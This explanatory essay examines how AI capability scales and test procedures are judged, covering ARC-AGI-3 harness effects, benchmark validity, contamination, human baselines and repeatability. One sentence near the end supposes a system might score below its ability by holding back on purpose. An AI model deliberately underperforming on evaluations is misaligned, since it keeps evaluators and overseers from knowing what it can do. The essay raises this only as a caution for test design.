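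The researchers tested the method on samples whose true success rates they knew, asking language models to estimate each full sample's rate from that of one subgroup. On ICAR, a public reasoning test, the models' average error was 3 to 4 percentage points, compared with about 7 points when the subgroup's rate was used unadjusted. On TIMSS, a school test of mathematics and science given in many countries, the models' error was 12 to 16 points, compared with about 13 for the unadjusted rate. The unadjusted TIMSS rates had a correlation of 0.83 with the true rates, compared with 0.71 for the best language model's estimates.

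The averages hide large differences between countries. The estimates had a correlation of about 0.59 with the real results in a group that included the United States, England and Australia, but 0.02 in a group that included Singapore, Finland and Egypt. Most of the world's people live outside the English-speaking countries, so this is a serious weakness in a scale for all of humanity.

The language models' estimates for the world's population also differed. On the ICAR items, DeepSeek's estimates differed from the sample's results by 17 points on average, and Grok 3's by 34. Romero and colleagues call these differences errors, but without a test of the world's population, nobody can tell which model's estimates were closer to the truth.

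Even a perfect estimate would need careful wording, because "all people" includes babies and people with dementia. A system can therefore score above the average human on this scale and still be well behind an educated adult. The proposal is more useful for lining up ADeLe's scales than for defining human level.

### Which scale predicts best?

The most useful test of a scale is whether it can predict results that weren't used to build it. The index does well at a fairly easy version of this test, in which other models have already taken the same benchmarks. When Ho and colleagues held back some scores and predicted them from the rest, the typical error was about 10 percentage points and the R² was 0.86. For example, if models at 150 and 156 on the index score 30% and 50% on a benchmark, a model at 162 should score about 70%. The index can't be used to estimate how hard a benchmark is until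 at least one model has taken it.

As a tougher check, Ho and colleagues fitted a line from their ability scores to time horizons on METR's tasks for about 60% of the models and used the rest for validation. The R² was 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for single benchmarks. Combining benchmarks therefore helps, though part of the match comes from newer models doing better on both measures.

The time horizon needs less information about a new task, only an estimate of how long it takes people. Fithian's version, which allows for the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, predicted held-back results better than METR's straight line did. But both used METR's own kind of task, and Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the scale does badly on other kinds. Naam cites internal data from OpenAI and Google in which AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than extrapolations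 from METR's chart imply. OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than those extrapolations predicted.

This is a stronger objection to the extrapolations than to the measurements. A computer can check the results of most of METR's tasks, and nobody should expect a time horizon measured on them to hold in an office where the goal is unclear and colleagues change their minds. But many people do apply it to such work, and Naam is right that data from real work should now count for more.

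ADeLe is the best designed of the three for unfamiliar tasks because it needs only an item's text and a system's profile. But its predictions can be no better than its ratings, and in the calibration by Romero and colleagues, the atypicality ratings had almost no relation to how hard people would find an item. The ratings might still predict AI failures well, since that calibration concerned only difficulty for people.

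A direct comparison would be fairly cheap. Researchers could write a few hundred new tasks, including some that need judgement, and use each scale to predict each model's probability of success on each task. The index would first need a few models' results on these tasks, and the time horizon would need measurements of how long some people take to do them. The researchers could then run the remaining models and compare the scales' predictions by log loss.

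## What must a test procedure control before its score can be trusted?

A good scale can't correct a score from a badly run test. If a nurse takes someone's temperature right after a hot drink, the reading will be wrong in any unit. Several things can distort AI test scores in a similar way, and the one that caused the most argument in 2026 is the harness.

### A model or a whole system?

ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on the same private ARC-AGI-3 games in two harnesses. In the standard harness, Astra reasons privately about the game each turn, then replies with a move and any notes to keep. The notes carry over to the next turn, but the private reasoning is discarded. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, keeps the private reasoning and summarises the conversation when it gets too long, which is called compaction.

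| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

Effort affects scores a lot in the standard harness but hardly at all in the Provider Adapter. TNW notes that Astra with no reasoning in the Provider Adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the standard harness by 34 points. This suggests that the lost thinking isn't the whole explanation, because a model that does no private reasoning has little of it to preserve. The way each harness handles the rest of the conversation probably accounts for much of the gap in the bottom row.

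OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two problems with the official harness of the time. It discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game afresh each turn. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, so Sol gradually lost its record of what it had tried. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping messages. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while its output fell to about a sixth of what it had been. OpenAI doesn't give a score for each setting alone, so outsiders can't tell which mattered more.

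ARC Prize prefers a neutral harness for two reasons. First, it gives every company's model the same minimal interface, so the models are easy to compare. Second, other harnesses can contain a lot of human ingenuity, and *ARC-AGI-3* argues that a general intelligence shouldn't need outside help with a new task, since the people tested didn't get any.

OpenAI replies that it trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning, and that its own products run them this way. On this argument, the official harness tested a system that hardly anybody uses.

 

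A shared interface is useful for comparing companies, though even a neutral one can suit one company's models better than another's. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports a dispute over whether ARC Prize had used an older OpenAI interface that lacked features Anthropic's already had. The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, because the human players could remember what they had been thinking one move earlier. *Universal Intelligence* similarly recommends that an expert examine people before even a written test, in case something as simple as poor eyesight makes the test unsuitable.

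François Chollet's reply to OpenAI was a sensible compromise. According to The Decoder, he accepts general settings that are available to any customer and weren't developed for ARC-AGI-3, but rejects harnesses that were built to solve the benchmark or that contain knowledge of its format. He concedes that companies will then use different settings, but thinks this is acceptable if they report the settings and the cost.

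Chollet's rule does not settle every case. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra built a route-finder, then added programs for combat and predicting patrols. Running code is a general ability that many products offer, but the human players had no code interpreter or even a scratch pad. ARC Prize therefore treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

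Burnell and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because companies often don't disclose how their systems work and the parts may be impossible to separate. A score for the model alone would also be a poor guide to how the system performs in use. The researchers admit that, awkwardly, this makes a model more "intelligent" when someone builds a better harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. If a system can search the internet during a test of its memory for historical events, the test measures how well it searches. At a minimum, they require that people taking the same test get the same tools.

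Testing the whole system is right for claims about AGI, because nobody will use the model without a harness. But the claim then applies only to that system, not to every product that uses the model. ARC Prize now publishes labeled scores with and without a harness, which is better than choosing one.

The labels matter most when people compare scores. The Decoder's headline reported OpenAI's claim that Sol beats Claude Opus 5, and the article gave scores of 38.3% for Sol and 30.2% for Opus 5. Sol's score came from running the public games in OpenAI's harness. Opus 5's was an official score, which ARC Prize bases on private games that it deliberately made harder. In the official harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the private ones. Comparing 38.3% with 30.2% therefore can't show which model was better.

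### Does the test measure what its name suggests?

A test can measure the wrong thing even when every setting is fixed. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences to see how well the designers had dealt with construct validity.

| What the reviewers looked for | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| A definition of what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
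| Evidence that the benchmark is valid | 53.4% |
| A comparison with people | 32.4% |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Among the benchmarks with a definition, 47.8% used one that other researchers would dispute, so only about 41% of all the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition. The review covers papers up to 2024 and leaves out tests that companies published without peer review. Pairs of reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the overall pattern.

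Bean and colleagues want designers to define what they measure, but one of their examples shows that the definition can be narrow. They judge GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to be generally valid as a test of school mathematics. The problem arises when someone cites it as a measure of reasoning in general. A test with a narrow definition can be useful before people agree on what reasoning is.

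Small design choices can make a test narrower than its designers intended. AIME, an American mathematics competition, doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. An AIME score therefore won't predict how well the model handles awkward numbers.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings to check whether the results matched the benchmarks' labels. If "reasoning" and "knowledge" are different abilities, two reasoning tests should agree with each other more than either agrees with a knowledge test, but often they didn't. Safety tests, by contrast, often agreed only weakly with each other despite sharing a label. In some cases, a shared format, such as multiple choice, affected agreement more than a shared subject.

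BBQ-accuracy seems to be mislabeled as a test of social bias, because its rankings of models match those of reasoning tests better than those of other bias tests. It is often the only bias test that companies report when they release a model, so a company could appear to have reduced its model's bias when it had mostly improved the model's reasoning.

The result for capability tests is harder to interpret because the models with published sizes ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, and size alone could have produced similar rankings on tests of different abilities. Desai and colleagues show that the labels don't separate the models, but this doesn't establish that the abilities are identical.

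### Seeing the game or understanding it?

ARC-AGI-3's designers meant it to test reasoning, but *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) argues that perception determines the results. Models usually receive each screen as a 64-by-64 grid of numbers, while people see a picture.

Banwait gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of one public game in four forms:

| What the model got | Actions used |
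|---|---|
| A grid of numbers | 200–300, without finishing |
| A picture | 12–24 |
| A picture and a description of its structure | 12 |
| All of this and the ability to run code | 6 |

People needed about ten. The difference between the first two rows is striking, but it comes from one trial of one model on one level. (It isn't clear how a single trial could produce a range.)

In a second experiment, the model failed a harder level with screenshots alone but solved it in six actions after reading a briefing. The briefing explained what the objects did and how the game worked, so it gave away much of what a player is supposed to discover. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved as dramatically on DiG-bench when given written rules, even though those games were already in text.

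Banwait also built an agent, Sarbloh, that turns each grid into a list of objects and a short geometric briefing. On the public games, it scored 59.4% without the briefing and 63.5% with it. If perception mainly determined the results, the briefing should have made a difference of more than four points. On the hidden competition games, Sarbloh scored 16.53 and an earlier winner scored 1.21, but Banwait's comparison table lists a newer underlying model for Sarbloh, which could explain much of the gap.

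*ARC-AGI-3* takes the opposite view, that perception doesn't limit leading models. Its main evidence is that Claude Opus 4.6, using the Duke harness, scored nearly perfectly on one game even though it still received the game as a grid. This evidence is also weak, because it covers only one game and the harness let the model examine earlier screens with code, which may have helped it perceive them.

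Astra's results are more decisive, because changing how the harness handled memory was enough to bring its score close to 100%. Astra's main obstacle was therefore memory. For weaker models it may well have been perception, as the text versions of five ARC-AGI-3 games in the DiG-bench study suggest. The same benchmark can measure different things in different models. To succeed, a system has to see the game, remember it, work out the rules and plan, so a very high score is evidence of all four abilities. A low score could come from a failure in any of them.

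Testers can find out what caused a low score by sorting the failures. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of visual reasoning, classified 8,573 failed first attempts by cause. Misreading what was visible accounted for 53%, misjudging what the picture implied but didn't show for 41%, and errors of logic for only 5%. A developer who saw only the overall score might have spent a year improving the model's logic, even though few of the failures came from it.

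### Has the system seen the answers?

Contamination can come from training on the test questions themselves or on thousands of similar ones. Gemini 3 used the correct ARC colours without being told them, which is good evidence that its training data included ARC material. This doesn't show how many points the material added to its score, since ARC Prize had published many puzzles.

Bean and colleagues mention a more direct check, in which other researchers wrote new questions of the same kind as those in GSM8K and models did significantly worse on them. If the new questions are no harder, the drop is a rough estimate of how much contamination had inflated the scores.

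Private questions help to prevent contamination. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* (2025) describes a test with 2,700 difficult academic questions and a further private set, which the organisers use to check whether models have overfitted to the public ones. This check works best when both sets are equally hard. It wouldn't work for ARC-AGI-3, where the private games are deliberately harder and less familiar, so we can't use Sol's drop from 13.3% to 7.8% to judge contamination. Even on an ordinary test, a model that had practised on thousands of similar questions could do well on both sets, leaving no gap to detect. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that private questions have to be different in kind from the public ones, as well as secret.

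Test games can also be kept secret to different degrees. ARC Prize divides its 110 private games into two equal sets. It tests commercial models on the "semi-private" set, which requires sending the games to the companies' servers and carries a small risk of a leak. It reserves the fully private set for its competition, where programs run on a single graphics card with no internet connection. The strongest models therefore can't be tested on the most secure games unless their owners hand over the models.

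Public scores deserve much less trust. To show why, ARC Prize released a harness that replays human moves and scores 100% on every public game. TNW reports that Nvidia's harness took Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level, but Banwait lists Nvidia's perfect score as a self-reported result on public games. The harness may be excellent, but the two figures come from different games and can't be compared directly.

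Even an uncontaminated test stops distinguishing between models once they all score near the maximum. Scale AI cites the saturation of MMLU and GPQA, two older tests of knowledge, as the reason for building Humanity's Last Exam. When a new test replaces an old one, the two scales have to be linked. The new test can also be biased, because designers tend to pick questions that current models get wrong. A model whose mistakes helped to choose the questions will score lower than an equally good model that wasn't involved.

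### Which people set the standard?

OpenAI estimates from the official game logs that the average human tester scored 48% on ARC-AGI-3, although a score of 100% is often called human level. Both can be right, because scores are measured against the median number of actions taken by people who finished the level.

Suppose ten people try a level and five finish it, in 20, 30, 40, 60 and 80 actions. With a baseline of 40 actions, the scoring rule gives the five finishers 115%, 115%, 100%, 44% and 25%, an average of 80%. The other five score zero, so the average for all ten is 40%, although the official human level is 100%.

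OpenAI had an obvious interest in a lower figure for human performance, because Sol's 38.3% looks very poor against 100% but only slightly below average against 48%. The estimate is still useful, and ARC Prize could settle the matter by publishing the average score of all players alongside the baseline.

The choice of games affects the human standard too. Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them could finish it. This supports the claim that people can solve every game, but not that most people can. The testers were 486 members of the public who came to a centre in San Francisco and received a fee of $115 to $140, plus $5 for each game they solved. ARC Prize left out sessions in which people rushed through the games without really trying. That seems reasonable, though it also removes some of the worst human results.

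The scores at launch, under ARC Prize's original, stricter baseline, also put the models in a different order. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* listed Gemini 3.1 Pro first with 0.37%, followed by GPT-5.4 with 0.26% and Claude Opus 4.6 with 0.25%. In the paper's later version, with the median baseline, Opus led with 0.5%, Gemini had 0.4% and GPT-5.4 had 0.2%. The differences are tiny, but they were enough to change the leading model between March and April. GPT-5.4's score also fell, which an easier baseline can't cause, so something else must have changed as well.

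Burnell and colleagues propose using a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. This would give "human level" much the same meaning on every test, but it would be a poor standard for a test of surgery, where the useful comparison is with surgeons. No group of people is right for every purpose, so testers have to say whom they chose and how they handled the results of those who failed.

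### Would the system get it right again?

*Universal Intelligence* lists repeatability among the first requirements of an intelligence test. Repeatability is difficult to achieve with language models because the same model can answer the same question differently each time.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how much scores on easy questions change when a model must be right every time rather than once. The test has 544 questions in groups of four close variants. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The best five of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When they had several tries and needed only one success, they scored 100%. When they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and variants, they averaged 85.8%.

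Single-try accuracy can't distinguish a model that always fails the same 3% of questions from one that has a 3% chance of failing any question on any try. Both score 97%. If a question counts only when the model answers it correctly four times in a row, the first model still scores 97%, but the second drops to 89%. A user could learn to avoid the first model's fixed weakness, but the second might fail on any question, which is worse for someone who wants to leave it unsupervised.

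The 85.8% doesn't estimate how often these models handle everyday requests reliably, because the researchers kept a starting question only if at least one of five earlier models had failed it at least once in four tries. They also selected for "shock value", meaning that a failure would look absurd. Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so a user who works only with text would probably see fewer mistakes. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* says that models have improved a lot on the test over the past six months and invites the public to submit questions that today's models still get wrong. New questions will keep the test hard but make scores from different months difficult to compare.

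Chance also affects the total score. If a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, the 95% interval runs from about 72% to 88%, so another model that scores 84% may be no better. If it gets 800 of 1,000 right, the interval narrows to about 77.5% to 82.5%. Scale AI ranks one model below another only when their intervals don't overlap. If three models have intervals of 28–32%, 26–30% and 23–27%, the first two tie for first place and the third ranks second, because only the first model's interval is entirely above the third's.

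Companies can also run a test several times and publish the result they like best. According to TNW, a Fortune reporter compared saved copies of OpenAI's announcement after the Astra launch and found that five figures had changed. These included Astra's hallucination rate and a rival's mathematics score, which went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. Sol's score on the ExploitBench test doubled to 11.5%, a result from a reasoning level that customers can't buy. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few points depending on the setup, which is true but doesn't explain a doubling. Two Stanford researchers also found that OpenAI's documentation for its hallucination test omitted the number of questions.

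Finally, a system may score below its ability because it misunderstood the instructions, had an unlucky run or held back on purpose. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which a model's best results came from answers it rarely gave, so it could do the tasks even though it usually failed them. If testers have ruled out leaked answers and other shortcuts, a score is best read as a lower bound on what the system can do.

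### Reporting a score

Anyone who publishes a score should:

- Name the exact model, harness, tools and effort setting, and give the cost. Astra's score on the same games ranged from 17.5% to 99.9%.
- Compare systems only on the same questions and under stated conditions. The comparison between Sol and Opus 5 mixed public games with private ones.
- Describe the tasks in plain words before giving the ability a name. GSM8K is a good test of school mathematics and a doubtful one of reasoning.
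- Sort the failures by cause. Without this, nobody can tell whether a low ARC-AGI-3 score comes from poor eyesight, poor memory or poor reasoning.
- Say who could have seen the questions. A program that replays human moves gets 100% on the public games.
- Say who the human players were, how many failed, and which statistic counts as human level. On ARC-AGI-3, the average tester's score was probably about half of it.
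- Give the number of questions and tries, an interval, and how often the system was right every time. On Humanity's First Exam, that last figure was about 11 points below single-try accuracy.
- Explain any later change to a published figure, as OpenAI should have done for the five it altered.
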